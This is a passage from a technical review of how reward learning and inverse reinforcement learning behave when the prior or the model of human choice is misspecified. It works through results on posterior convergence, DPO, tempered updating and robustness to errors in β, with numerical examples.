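When a person's reward can change at every step, each step has its own shaping function, so even more rewards fit the behaviour. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) assume that the person is soft-optimal over a fixed number of steps. To narrow the set of possible rewards, they also assume either that the reward changes rarely or that it combines a few unknown features.

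For rewards that change rarely, the algorithm looks for the reward sequence with the fewest changes that is compatible with the behaviour. It starts at the last step and works backwards, extending the current interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour. When none can, it records a change and starts a new interval. This greedy approach finds the true minimum because whether a constant reward fits an interval doesn't depend on the later rewards, since shaping with the same v at every step can absorb any change in the value of what comes after the interval.

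Shehab and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares over 50 steps, with the reward changing at five random times. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes. It also found all five from 8 million demonstrations, but averaged only 3.5 from 1 million and 1.1 from 200,000. With too little data, it explained the behaviour with fewer changes than there were. These scores don't measure whether it inferred the right rewards.

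A rough calculation shows why the algorithm needed so much data. If 200,000 demonstrations visited the squares evenly, each square would be observed 8,000 times at each step. For an action taken 20% of the time, the algorithm would allow an error of about 0.14 in the log-probability. Some of the true changes in reward were no larger than 0.1, so the algorithm could miss them. With 8 million demonstrations, the allowed error would be about 0.02.

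The second assumption is that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of a few fixed features, with weights that change from step to step. If the rewards for each step form the columns of a matrix, the rank of the matrix is the number of features needed. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

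The researchers tested this with a simulated agent whose interest in a home square and a water square varied over time. The method recovered both features accurately. However, many sets of features describe the same rewards, and the researchers used the true features to choose which set to display. They also used the inferred rewards to predict behaviour in two new grids, one with barriers and one with squares that were hard to leave. The scores below are log-likelihoods of the agent's true optimal behaviour, so higher (closer to zero) is better.

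| Source of the prediction | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward inferred with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Behaviour copied from the original grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Reward inferred with weights that follow a random walk | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Reward inferred as constant over time | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The method that assumed a constant reward ruled out the true reward, and it did worse than copying the old behaviour in both grids. The random-walk method correctly assumed the process that generated the weights, but in the grid with barriers it also did worse than copying. The random-walk method can't handle large datasets and had far fewer demonstrations in the recovery tests, so the comparison doesn't show that a low-rank assumption is better than an accurate prior on the weights.

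### The shape of the prior

Often a designer knows only that most rewards are probably small. For this case, Ramachandran and Amir suggested a prior peaked at zero, which could be a normal distribution or a Laplace distribution. The Laplace distribution with scale b has a density at reward r proportional to exp(−|r|/b), which gives it a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution.

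The prior's tails affect how much data it takes to recognise a strong preference. Suppose β = 1 and the true Δ is 5, but the learner also considers Δ = 4. The probability of choosing A is 99.3% under the true value and 98.2% under the alternative. The KL divergence is only 0.0047 per choice, so if the prior even modestly favours the smaller value, it takes many choices to overcome.

| Prior for Δ | Weight of 4 relative to 5 | Choices needed to draw level |
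|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 1.6 | 105 |
| Laplace, standard deviation 1 | 4.1 | 300 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 90 | 950 |
| Uniform from −4.5 to 4.5 | infinite | never |

A uniform prior gives every reward within its bound the same probability density. The normal and Laplace priors give even very large rewards nonzero density, and the Laplace prior penalizes large rewards less than the normal prior does.

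The prior's shape also affects what the learner infers about anything behaviour doesn't determine. Suppose again that A is worth 2.2 more than B. With independent standard normal priors on the two rewards, the probability that B is better than nothing was 6%. It is 12% with Laplace priors of the same standard deviation, 21% with uniform priors from −3 to 3, and zero with uniform priors from −2 to 2.

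Under a Laplace prior, the most probable reward compatible with the behaviour is the one whose absolute values have the smallest total. Designers sometimes choose this prior because they expect most rewards to be exactly zero, but the most probable reward need not have the most zeros or be the true one. In the two-state example, a reward of 1 for each action that leads to state 1 has a total of 2, while a reward of 0.53 for staying in one state and −0.53 for staying in the other has a total of 1.05. Both have two zeros, and the second is the most probable compatible reward whichever one the person has.

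A prior can also come from the rewards inferred for other people or tasks. In the sepsis simulation, Mandyam and colleagues gave a competing method a normal prior with the mean and variance of the rewards from the earlier tasks. That method's results were erratic, which they attribute to the prior's large variance. Their own method used the earlier tasks in the likelihood instead, and performed as well or better when it had fewer than 1,000 new demonstrations.

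In simulations, researchers know the true reward, and this can also influence their choice of prior. On the 10 × 10 grid, Mandyam and colleagues centred the prior for both weights on 0 when the true weights were −1 and 1. When both true weights were 1, they centred the prior on 0.5 and halved its variance, which made the true weights easier to recover.

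## Learning when the prior excludes the true reward

When the prior rules out the true reward, the posterior usually concentrates increasingly on whichever remaining candidate best predicts the person's choices, even if those predictions are poor.

### Convergence to the nearest candidate

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when none of the candidates is true, under certain conditions nearly all of the posterior probability ends up on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. He called this set the asymptotic carrier. If the set has more than one member, the posterior may never settle. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior settles on a single point.

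Suppose two wrong candidates have KL divergences of 0.09 and 0.20 from the true distribution. Each observation adds an average of 0.11, the difference between them, to the log odds in favour of the nearer one. After 100 observations, the log odds have risen by about 11, which multiplies the odds by about 60,000. Divergences of 5.09 and 5.20 would give the same increase, because Bayes' theorem only compares the candidates with one another. The posterior therefore does not show that all of them are far from the truth.

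*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to very large sets of candidates and derived how fast the posterior converges. The prior must give enough probability to candidates that are almost as near to the truth as the nearest one, and the set must not be too complex. If the set of predicted distributions is convex, so that any mixture of two members is also a member, at most one can be nearest. The posterior approaches this candidate roughly as fast as it would approach the truth under a correct model of the same complexity.

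The nearest candidate can still be useful. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner can find the right curve even if it wrongly assumes normally distributed errors. In reward learning, the harm depends on what the prior leaves out and how someone later uses the inferred reward.

### A bound that is too tight

In an earlier example, a person picked A 90% of the time (β = 1, Δ = 2.2), but a reward bound of 0.5 limited the learner to values of Δ up to 1.

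| Δ | Predicted probability of A | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.09 |
| 2.2 (excluded) | 90% | 0 |

The divergence keeps falling as Δ increases to the bound, so the posterior converges on Δ = 1. If the prior is uniform over the allowed values, the posterior's standard deviation after 1,000 choices is about 0.006. A learner with a wide enough bound would get the right answer, but its standard deviation would be about 0.105, roughly 18 times as large. The learner with the false bound looks more precise because the log-likelihood is still rising steeply at the bound, so uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Near the true value the log-likelihood is almost flat, and uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

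Suppose a machine could secure A instead of B, with a penalty of 1.5. The person would gain 0.7 overall, but the machine would calculate a loss of 0.5 and choose B.

A tight bound can also distort differences that would fit within it. Say three options have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, so the person picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If the learner assumes that rewards span at most 1, the nearest candidate puts the best option 0.81 above the middle one and the middle one only 0.19 above the worst. The true difference between the middle and worst options is 1, which the bound allows. If the best option were unavailable, the learner would predict that the person picks the better of the other two 55% of the time, when the true figure is 73%.

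The posterior's width can be wrong even as a measure of uncertainty about the nearest candidate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that in smooth models the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred in the right place for the nearest candidate, but not necessarily with the right spread. For example, suppose a person rates the same item repeatedly and the learner assumes that the ratings have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is really 2, the learner's 95% interval contains the person's long-run average rating only 67% of the time. If it is 0.5, the interval almost always contains that average. The interval can therefore be too narrow or too wide, and *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) confirms this for models with several layers of unknowns. *Variational bagging*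 (2025) proposes averaging over resampled copies of the data to get more reliable intervals. But with the bound at 0.5, even an interval of the right width would be around 1, not 2.2.

### A missing feature

Suppose a tenant values an extra room at 1 and a quiet street at 3. In the local market, every choice is between a flat with one more room and a flat on a quieter street. The larger flat is worth 1 − 3 = −2 relative to the quieter one, so with β = 1 the tenant picks it 12% of the time. A learner that records only the number of rooms estimates that an extra room is worth −2.

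This candidate has a KL divergence of zero, so it predicts the tenant's choices perfectly, and more data from the same market would only make the learner more certain. The error becomes harmful when noise no longer varies between flats. In a new building where all the flats are equally quiet, a machine using the inferred reward would choose a one-room flat over a four-room one. It would calculate a gain of 6, while the tenant would lose 3.

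Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. Its size depends on which choices the learner observes. Suppose some of the tenant's choices are between equally quiet flats that differ by one room. The learner still assigns a single value to rooms, so it matches how often, on average, the tenant picks the larger flat.

| Share of choices between equally quiet flats | Inferred value of a room |
|---|---|
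| 0% | −2.00 |
| 25% | −0.98 |
| 50% | −0.30 |
| 75% | 0.31 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

The learner gets the sign wrong until about 62% of the choices are between equally quiet flats. If it had recorded both features, the mix of choices would have affected only the precision of its estimates, as long as both kinds of choice appeared.

The same dependence appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains language models on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. DPO treats the model's probabilities as an implicit reward, so it can represent only rewards that some setting of the model's parameters would produce. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that DPO finds the nearest of these rewards in KL divergence, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the true reward is among them, DPO finds it. Otherwise,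 the result generally depends on the mix of pairs, and the trained model may reverse a preference or earn a lower average reward than before training.

If a learner only has to imitate an expert in the same environment, its shortfall can be limited by how close the nearest available policy is to the expert's. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, study learners whose available policies don't include the expert's. For a finite set of policies, known transition probabilities and rewards between 0 and 1, they give an algorithm that is guaranteed to fall short of the expert by no more than the sum of two terms. The first shrinks with more demonstrations. The second is 3/(1 − γ) times the distance between how often the expert takes each action in each state and how often the closest available policy does.

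In the old housing market, the learner that ignored noise could imitate the tenant perfectly, so this distance was zero. The guarantee doesn't cover the new building, because the tenant's choices there would be different.

### Two candidates equally near

Suppose a designer believes that a person prefers either A by 1 or B by 1, and gives each a prior probability of 50%. The person is actually indifferent. Both candidates then have a KL divergence of 0.12 from the truth.

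With β = 1, a choice of A is e times as likely under Δ = 1 as under Δ = −1. Each choice of A therefore adds 1 to the log odds in favour of Δ = 1, and each choice of B subtracts 1. Because the person picks each option half the time, the log odds follow a random walk. After 10,000 choices, they have mean 0 and standard deviation 100. The learner then has a 96% chance of being more than 99% sure of one candidate, and the odds are typically about 10²⁹ to one.

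A random walk of this kind keeps returning to zero, although the gaps between returns can be very long. With enough data, the learner will therefore swing from near-certainty that the person prefers A to near-certainty that they prefer B, and back. While a machine is sure that Δ is 1, it would give up almost a full unit of reward to obtain A for someone who doesn't care which option they get. Berk gave another example in which the posterior fails to converge in any sense.

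Kleijn and van der Vaart describe a similar tie between normal distributions and call it somewhat artificial. An exact tie is unlikely, but even if the person picks A 51% of the time, which makes Δ = 1 the nearer candidate, the learner will still favour Δ = −1 after 100 choices in about 38% of records. The drift towards Δ = 1 doesn't match the standard deviation of the random walk until about 2,500 choices.

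The gap between the two candidates causes the problem. If the prior had covered every value from −1 to 1, the predicted probabilities of A would have formed an interval, which is convex, and the posterior would have concentrated on 0.

### When the posterior misses the nearest candidate

For more complicated models, the posterior can fail to converge on the nearest candidate, even when that candidate is unique. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) demonstrates this by simulation. In an example from the longer 2014 version, a learner fits a polynomial to points on a graph. About half the points lie exactly at (0, 0), and the others are scattered around height zero with random errors. The candidates are polynomials of various degrees, each with errors that have the same spread everywhere.

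That assumption is false, but the flat line is the right curve, is the nearest candidate in KL divergence, and starts with substantial prior probability. Yet with 100 points the learner favours wiggly curves that predict new points badly. The main experiments use many independent input variables instead of powers of one variable, and there the posterior moves to increasingly complicated models as data accumulate.

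This happens because a Bayesian prediction averages over many candidates, and an average can have a shape that no single candidate has. Many of the wiggly curves pass close to (0, 0) but disagree elsewhere, so together they predict little spread at (0, 0) and more elsewhere, which matches the data better than any one candidate can. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. It can help a learner that only needs to assign probabilities to new observations, but it gives a worse answer to a learner that needs the underlying curve.

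The example involves regression, not rewards, and Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that whether the same thing happens with real data still needs study. But the usual summary of the theory, that a posterior always converges to the nearest candidate, omits conditions that can fail in fairly ordinary models.

### When the prior is only misleading

A soft misspecification, in which the prior includes the truth but gives it too little weight, does less lasting harm. Suppose the learner with the tight bound had given Δ = 2.2 a prior probability of 1% and Δ = 1 the other 99%. The two values would have become equally probable after about 52 choices. The harm depends on the decisions the learner makes before then.

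Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, put a limit on this cost in bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees the reward it brings. The average rewards of the actions come from a true prior, but the learner uses a different one. In each round it draws a candidate at random from its posterior and takes the best action under that candidate, a method called Thompson sampling. Over H rounds, the wrong prior lowers the expected total reward by at most

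2 · H² · TV · B.

B is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two actions. TV is the total variation distance between the priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

The H² factor comes from comparing a learner that uses the true prior with one that uses the wrong prior. In each round, on average, the probability that they act differently is at most 2 · TV. Over H rounds, the probability that their histories diverge is at most 2 · H · TV. If they do, the loss can be as much as B in every round, or BH in total.

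With B = 1 and a distance of 0.01, the limit over ten rounds is 2, out of a possible loss of 10. Over fifty rounds it is 50, which is already the largest possible loss. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in the worst case the loss can grow with the square of H, when H is small compared with 1/TV and there are many more actions than rounds. Over a very long horizon, the learner has time to correct a prior that gives the truth any weight, so the theorem is most useful for short tasks.

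The reward bound B is essential because total variation depends only on probabilities, not on the size of the rewards. Two priors can be only 0.01 apart even if one of them includes a 1% chance that some action is worth a million. A learner that missed that action would lose an average of 10,000 per round. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a version without a bound, for priors whose tails are about as thin as those of a normal distribution. Both conditions apply to the true prior, so a designer can't satisfy them by giving the learner a bounded one.

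The decision rule must also respond gradually to changes in the posterior. Thompson sampling does, but a rule that takes an action whenever it has any chance of being the best does not. Simchowitz and colleagues show that such a rule can behave very differently under two almost identical priors.

The theorem allows the assumed prior to exclude some possibilities completely, provided that they are rare under the true prior, but it limits only the average loss. If the prior excludes 1% of people, the loss for each of them could be as large as BH, and together they would add only 0.01 · BH to the average. For a single person with a fixed reward, the true prior puts all its probability on that reward. Its distance from any continuous prior is then 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

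The theorem also concerns bandit learners, which see the rewards of their own actions, whereas a value learner sees only a person's choices. Simchowitz and colleagues extend their result to a much more general class of decision problems with hidden states, but the proof still assumes that the learner knows how its observations depend on the truth, which in reward learning means knowing the person's choice rule.

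If the learner faces many related tasks, it can estimate the prior from earlier ones. For one family of priors, the number of tasks needed to get within a total variation distance ε of the true prior grows as 1/ε², and roughly as the square of the number of actions. In a simulation with six actions and ten rounds per task, a learner that estimated only the prior's averages did much worse than one that also estimated how the actions' rewards vary together. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, the learner that estimated both did about as well as one given the true prior.

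Owhadi and Scovel (2013) are much more pessimistic. In *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*, they argue that for any Bayesian model with a finite number of parameters, there is another model within an arbitrarily small total variation distance that leads to the opposite conclusion, however much data the learner has.

Suppose, for example, that a person makes 1,000 choices, 90% of them A. Any ordinary candidate gives the exact sequence a probability of at most about e⁻³²⁵. Now add a hypothesis, with a prior probability of one in a million, that the person was bound to make exactly these choices but prefers B. It gives the sequence a probability of 1, so it receives almost all of the posterior probability. This doesn't contradict the theorem about bandits, which averages over all the data that might have occurred. Someone would have to know the choices in advance to include this hypothesis in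 the prior, so the example is a better argument against adding hypotheses after seeing the data than against priors in general.

### Repairs and their costs

The most direct fix is to widen the prior's support. For the person who picks A 90% of the time, even a small prior weight on Δ = 2.2 was enough. For the indifferent person, if Δ = 0 had a prior probability of 1% and the two other values split the rest equally, its posterior probability would match that of either one after about 32 choices on average. But a wider reward bound also readmits rewards that differ only by shaping, and it can greatly increase the data needed to guarantee a good estimate.

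Widening the range of values for a room wouldn't have helped the learner that ignored noise. It needed a feature for quiet, and even that isn't enough. In the original market, the learner can infer from the tenant's choices only that a room is worth 2 less than a quiet street. If the two values have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the learner's best estimate is −1 for a room and 1 for quiet. The sign for rooms is still wrong, but the learner gives a 32% probability to rooms having a positive value. More choices from this market won't change that figure, so the learner has to see the tenant choose between equally quiet flats.

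Designers can add only the features and values they think of, so they can also include a catch-all hypothesis that none of the named candidates is right. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that learners usually infer which candidate is correct without checking whether any of them is.

A simple catch-all treats every probability of choosing A as equally likely in advance. Suppose the catch-all has a prior probability of 1% and Δ = 1 has the other 99%. If the person then picks A in 90 of 100 choices, the catch-all's probability rises to 84%. If Δ = 1 and Δ = −1 instead share the 99% and the person picks each option 50 times, the catch-all's probability rises to 99.5%.

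A probable catch-all shows that the learner's candidates are wrong, but not what the person wants, so someone still has to decide what a machine should do in that case. The catch-all also fails to detect the missing feature, because the learner that counts only rooms already predicts how often the tenant picks the larger flat. The designer also has to choose how flexible to make the catch-all. A very flexible one spreads its probability over so many patterns that it needs a lot of data to become more probable than the candidates, while one tailored to the observed choices would always end up more probable.

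Another repair, tempered updating, weakens the effect of each observation by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. Setting η to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, while setting it to 0 leaves the posterior equal to the prior. In Grünwald and van Ommen's polynomial example, an η of about 0.4 largely eliminated the overfitting.

For the indifferent person, tempering with η = 0.01 reduces the standard deviation of the log odds after 10,000 choices from 100 to 1, so the learner usually stays unsure. But tempering slows learning when one of the candidates is right. If Δ is 1, the learner needs about 10 choices on average to become 99% sure of it with ordinary updating, and about 1,000 with tempered updating.

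The best η depends on the unknown truth. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, treating η as one more unknown in Bayes' theorem didn't lower it nearly enough. Their method, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order and, for each η, tests how well candidates drawn from the tempered posterior predict the next observation. It then picks the η whose candidates predicted best. SafeBayes predicted much better than ordinary updating when the model was wrong, and hardly any worse when the model was right.

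Tempering changes how fast the posterior moves, but not which candidate is nearest. With any fixed η above zero, the learner with the tight bound still converges on Δ = 1, and the learner that ignores noise still concludes that a room is worth −2. SafeBayes wouldn't help either learner much, because it picks a low η only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, and both posteriors concentrate quickly. Grünwald and van Ommen confirm in the supplement to their 2017 paper that neither tempering nor SafeBayes can solve some of the problems caused by a wrong model.

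## Small errors in the model of human choice

A learner can infer the wrong reward if its model of how the person chooses is wrong, even when its prior includes the true reward. No simple formula describes human choice exactly, so every such model is wrong to some degree. A nearly correct model often leads to a nearly correct reward, but some very small errors reverse the inferred preferences.

### What it means to tolerate an error

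Skalse and Abate call the learner's assumed choice rule f and the person's actual rule g. Both turn a reward function into a policy. A person with the true reward r behaves according to g(r), and a learner with unlimited data settles on some reward r̂ that explains this behaviour, so that f(r̂) = g(r). The assumed rule is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

- Every r̂ that the learner could settle on is close enough to r, whatever r is.
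- The person never behaves in a way that f rules out under every reward.
- The learner would also get close enough to r if the person did follow f.
- f and g are different.

"Close enough" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies, that they rank all policies in the same order, or that the distance between them, on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier, is at most some ε. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other. When there is only a single choice and nothing follows it, the learner can therefore get the scale wrong and add any constant, but it must get the relative sizes of the gaps between the options' rewards right.

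### A wrong β and little else

If the inferred reward must preserve the full ordering of policies, the only error the Boltzmann model can contain is a wrong β. The true β can even differ from one reward function to another. A learner that assumes half the true β infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, which does not change the ordering. Skalse and Abate prove the same for the soft-optimal model.

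Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, and a person picks them 60%, 25% and 15% of the time. No value of β produces these rates. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 0.88 between the first two options and 0.51 between the last two. It ranks the options correctly, but a machine using the inferred reward can still choose wrongly between the middle option and a lottery that gives the best option 40% of the time and the worst otherwise. The lottery is really worth 0.8 and the middle option 1. Under the inferred reward, measured from the worst option, the lottery is worth 0.55 and the middle option 0.51, so the machine picks the lottery.

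The learner can succeed despite much larger errors in the model if it only has to find the optimal policies. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats the most common action in each state as the best one, so it succeeds with anyone who, like the person in the example, takes the best action more often than any other.

Scale is the safe thing to get wrong, because an error about how strongly a choice rule responds to the scale of rewards changes only the scale of the inferred reward. A useful continuous rule, in which small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour, has to respond to scale. If it did not, shrinking a reward towards zero would leave behaviour unchanged, so by continuity behaviour would be the same as under a reward of zero everywhere. This would hold for every reward, so people would act alike whatever they wanted.

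The optimality model tolerates no error. Even when the model is right, optimal behaviour usually does not determine the ranking of policies, so the third condition fails. A learner that needs only the optimal policies can meet that condition by assuming that the person takes all optimal actions equally often, but this version tolerates no error either. The learner infers a reward for which the assumed rule predicts the observed behaviour. If that reward has the right optimal policies, the rule predicts the same behaviour for the true reward, which means the person was following the rule.

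Small errors about the environment can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate show that a model tolerates no error in the transition rule if redistribution leaves its predictions unchanged. They also show that it tolerates no error in γ if shaping leaves its predictions unchanged and actions affect the next state. Both results apply to all three standard models. However small the error, the learner can't guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true reward.

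Small errors in the model of human choice cause damage for the same reason that a change of environment does. Shaping or redistribution that cancels out in the environment the learner assumes doesn't cancel out in the person's real one. A reward bound limits the damage here too.

Knowing some of the rewards helps too. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational commuter has γ = 0.85 and values the direct train at 8. The learner assumes γ = 0.9, but is given β and the fact that the onward trains are worth 9 on average. It infers 8.45 for the direct train. The error of 0.45 is the error in γ, 0.05, multiplied by 9.

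### Nearly equal behaviour, opposite preferences

Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of human choice provides the more general guarantee that every choice rule close enough to the assumed one leads to a reward close to the true one. They also prove that a model provides this guarantee exactly when rewards that are far apart always produce behaviours that are far apart.

If some policies are better than others under a reward, reversing the reward's sign reverses the ranking of policies, so the distance between the two rewards is 1. Multiplying both rewards by a tiny positive number preserves their rankings but brings them close to zero, where a continuous model of human choice predicts nearly the same behaviour for each. A small error in the model can then turn the behaviour predicted for one reward into the behaviour predicted for the other.

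Fixing the length of the reward vector excludes rewards close to zero, but a small error in the model of human choice can still reverse the inferred preference, because the length can come from parts of the reward that don't affect choices. For a single choice between two options, the rewards (c + δ, c − δ) and (c − δ, c + δ) have the same length and opposite rankings. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, the person picks the first option 50.5% of the time under the first reward and 49.5% under the second. If someone with the first reward absent-mindedly takes the second option one time in fifty, their rate of choosing the first falls to 49.5% and the learner infers the opposite preference. The general proof also adds one large shaping term to two tiny opposite rewards. An upper bound doesn't prevent this reversal either, since both rewards can lie well within it.

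A lower limit on the size of the part of the reward that affects choices, which is Δ in the single choice, would help. If Δ is at least 1 in size and β = 1, the person picks the better option at least 73% of the time, so an error has to move the choice rate by more than 23 percentage points to make the worse option look better.

In general, the Boltzmann and soft-optimal models are robust to small errors if the size of the reward has both a lower and an upper limit. Once the parts of each reward that have no effect on behaviour are removed, the rewards whose remaining size lies between the two limits form a closed and bounded set. On this set the model is continuous and predicts different behaviour for different rewards, so by a standard theorem nearly equal behaviours come from nearly equal rewards. Because none of the rewards is tiny, nearly equal rewards also rank policies similarly. So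 for any tolerated distance between rewards, some positive amount of error in the behaviour is safe, as long as the model can still produce the behaviour the learner sees.

The upper bound is necessary because very large rewards make different preferences hard to tell apart. With β = 1, if one person's rewards for three options are (30, 20, 0) and another's are (30, 0, 20), both pick the first option more than 99.99% of the time. They disagree about which of the other two options is better, but their choice rates for each option differ by less than 0.005 percentage points.

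A lower limit is a strong claim because it excludes anyone who is nearly indifferent. The reversals it prevents may also do little harm. At δ = 0.01, picking the wrong option reduces the person's reward by only 0.02. But the size of this loss depends on β. If β is really 0.01, a person who picks the first option 50.5% of the time prefers it by 2, so a reversal reduces their reward by 2.

### How a bound can make a wrong β harmful

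The Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β, but setting β to 1 may be unsafe when the learner has a reward bound. Suppose three options are worth 1, 0.6 and −1 to a person with β = 5, who picks them 88.1%, 11.9% and 0.004% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 and has no bound recovers rewards of 5, 3 and −5, up to an additive constant, which are correct apart from their scale.

If the learner also assumes that no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, it can no longer infer these rewards. The best fit assigns 1 to the top option and −1 to the bottom one, and sets the middle one to −0.87 to match how often the person picks it. The person's actual rewards satisfy the bound, and the error in β alone would not have changed the ordering, but together the bound and the error make a good option look almost as bad as the worst.

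A coin toss between the best and worst options is worth 0 to this person, so the middle option is better by 0.6. Under the bounded estimate, the coin toss is better by 0.87. The damage grows with the error in β:

| Person's true β | Inferred middle reward, assuming β = 1 and a bound of 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 1.1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.08 |
| 5 | −0.87 |

An error of 10% barely matters. Once the true β exceeds about 2.8, a machine would choose the coin toss.

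This doesn't contradict the theorem about β, because the bound breaks the second condition in the definition of robustness. A person with β = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1 can favour one option over another by at most 7.4 to one, but this person favours the best option over the worst by about 22,000 to one.

Villin and colleagues state a similar requirement for their method, which limits the length of the vector of feature weights. An expert with a different β behaves like one with the assumed β and rescaled weights. The rescaled weights must also satisfy the limit, so

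(true β / assumed β) × (length of the true weights) ≤ the bound on the length.

Treated as weights, the three rewards in the example have length 1.54, so the bound must be at least 7.7. The method also requires the rescaled weights to be close to the true ones. For a single choice with an assumed β of 1 and features of length 1, the two sets of weights can differ by at most 0.5. In the example they differ by about 6, so the guarantee wouldn't apply even with a much looser bound.

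When both conditions hold, the upper bound on the regret added by a wrong β grows with the square of the relative error, so a 20% error in β gives a bound four times as large as a 10% error does. A wrong β adds regret even though it preserves the ordering of policies, because regret in this theory includes the entropy bonus, and rewards on the wrong scale give that bonus too much or too little weight.

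Overestimating β is safer for the ordering, because it shrinks the inferred rewards and keeps them within the bound. If the learner assumed β = 25, it would recover 0.2, 0.12 and −0.2. But the scale would still be wrong. Replacing the middle option with the best one is worth 0.4 to the person, but only 0.08 under these rewards, so a machine using them would not make the replacement if it meant giving up 0.1 of reward.

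### Conditions that keep the error in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although their first theorem is negative. They measure error in the assumed choice rule by its KL divergence from the person's actual rule, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed rule and any set of demonstrations, they construct a person who almost follows the assumed rule but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. Each demonstrated action is the one this person was most likely to take.

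The error in the parameters can be at least half the width of their allowed range. The figure in the theorem is slightly higher, but an estimate in the middle of the range can't be off by more than half the width. Bounding the parameters therefore limits the error, which could otherwise be arbitrarily large.

In one example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether high or low numbers bring more reward. The learner sees a single choice, the number 1, and infers that θ is near 1. But θ could be near 0 if a person with that reward greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. Narrowing the interval makes the divergence as small as we like. The example is contrived because it fits the person's quirk to data the learner has already seen. Such a person would also rarely pick a number in the interval, so the recorded choice isn't typical of them.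 Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result unlikely to matter in practice.

Their positive theorem makes two assumptions. A single θ must fit the data best, which rules out ambiguities such as shaping. The choice rules must also be strongly log-concave, meaning that the log-probability of every choice, as a function of θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least some c > 0. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence,

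where the divergence is an average over the states that the person visits, under their true reward.

With unlimited data, this result follows from a short argument that needs log-concavity only for the assumed rule. The inferred θ fits the behaviour at least as well as the true θ. Its average log-likelihood exceeds that of the true θ by at most the KL divergence, which is the difference a perfect fit would achieve. Because of the curvature, the inferred θ's average log-likelihood also exceeds the true θ's by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two values.

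The bound on rewards matters because it determines c. For a single choice between two options with an assumed β of 1, the curvature at Δ is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking A. This falls towards zero as Δ grows, so without a bound no positive c exists. With a bound, c is the curvature at the largest allowed Δ:

| Largest allowed Δ | 2/c | Largest error in Δ when the divergence is 0.001 |
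|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 300 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 44,000 | 6.6 |

The error in Δ is proportional to the square root of the divergence, so halving the guaranteed error requires reducing the divergence to a quarter. The exponential factor is the same one that appeared in the sample sizes. When the person rarely makes mistakes, a slightly wrong model of those mistakes has the same effect as a small sample of them.

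Log-concavity requires that an action which loses appeal as θ rises never regains it, and this can fail for ordinary reasons. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where moving up is optimal when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

There are also upper limits on the divergence caused by a wrong belief about transitions or a wrong discount factor. Both limits are proportional to the size of the error and to the reward bound, but they are loose. With two actions, a reward bound of 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit is 3.6, yet a learner that predicted 50% for every choice would never have a divergence above 0.69.

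Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward, that log-concavity is an opaque condition, and that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of how different two rewards are. The last objection explains much of their disagreement with Hong and colleagues. Mistaking the reward (c + 0.01, c − 0.01) for (c − 0.01, c + 0.01) is a squared error of only 0.0008 by Hong and colleagues' measure, but the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's. The smaller figure is more relevant to someone who knows the reward's scale and will use it for similar choices. The objection about log-concavity is weaker if only the assumed choice rule has to meet the condition, since a designer can check that rule.

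### Tests with simulated and human demonstrators

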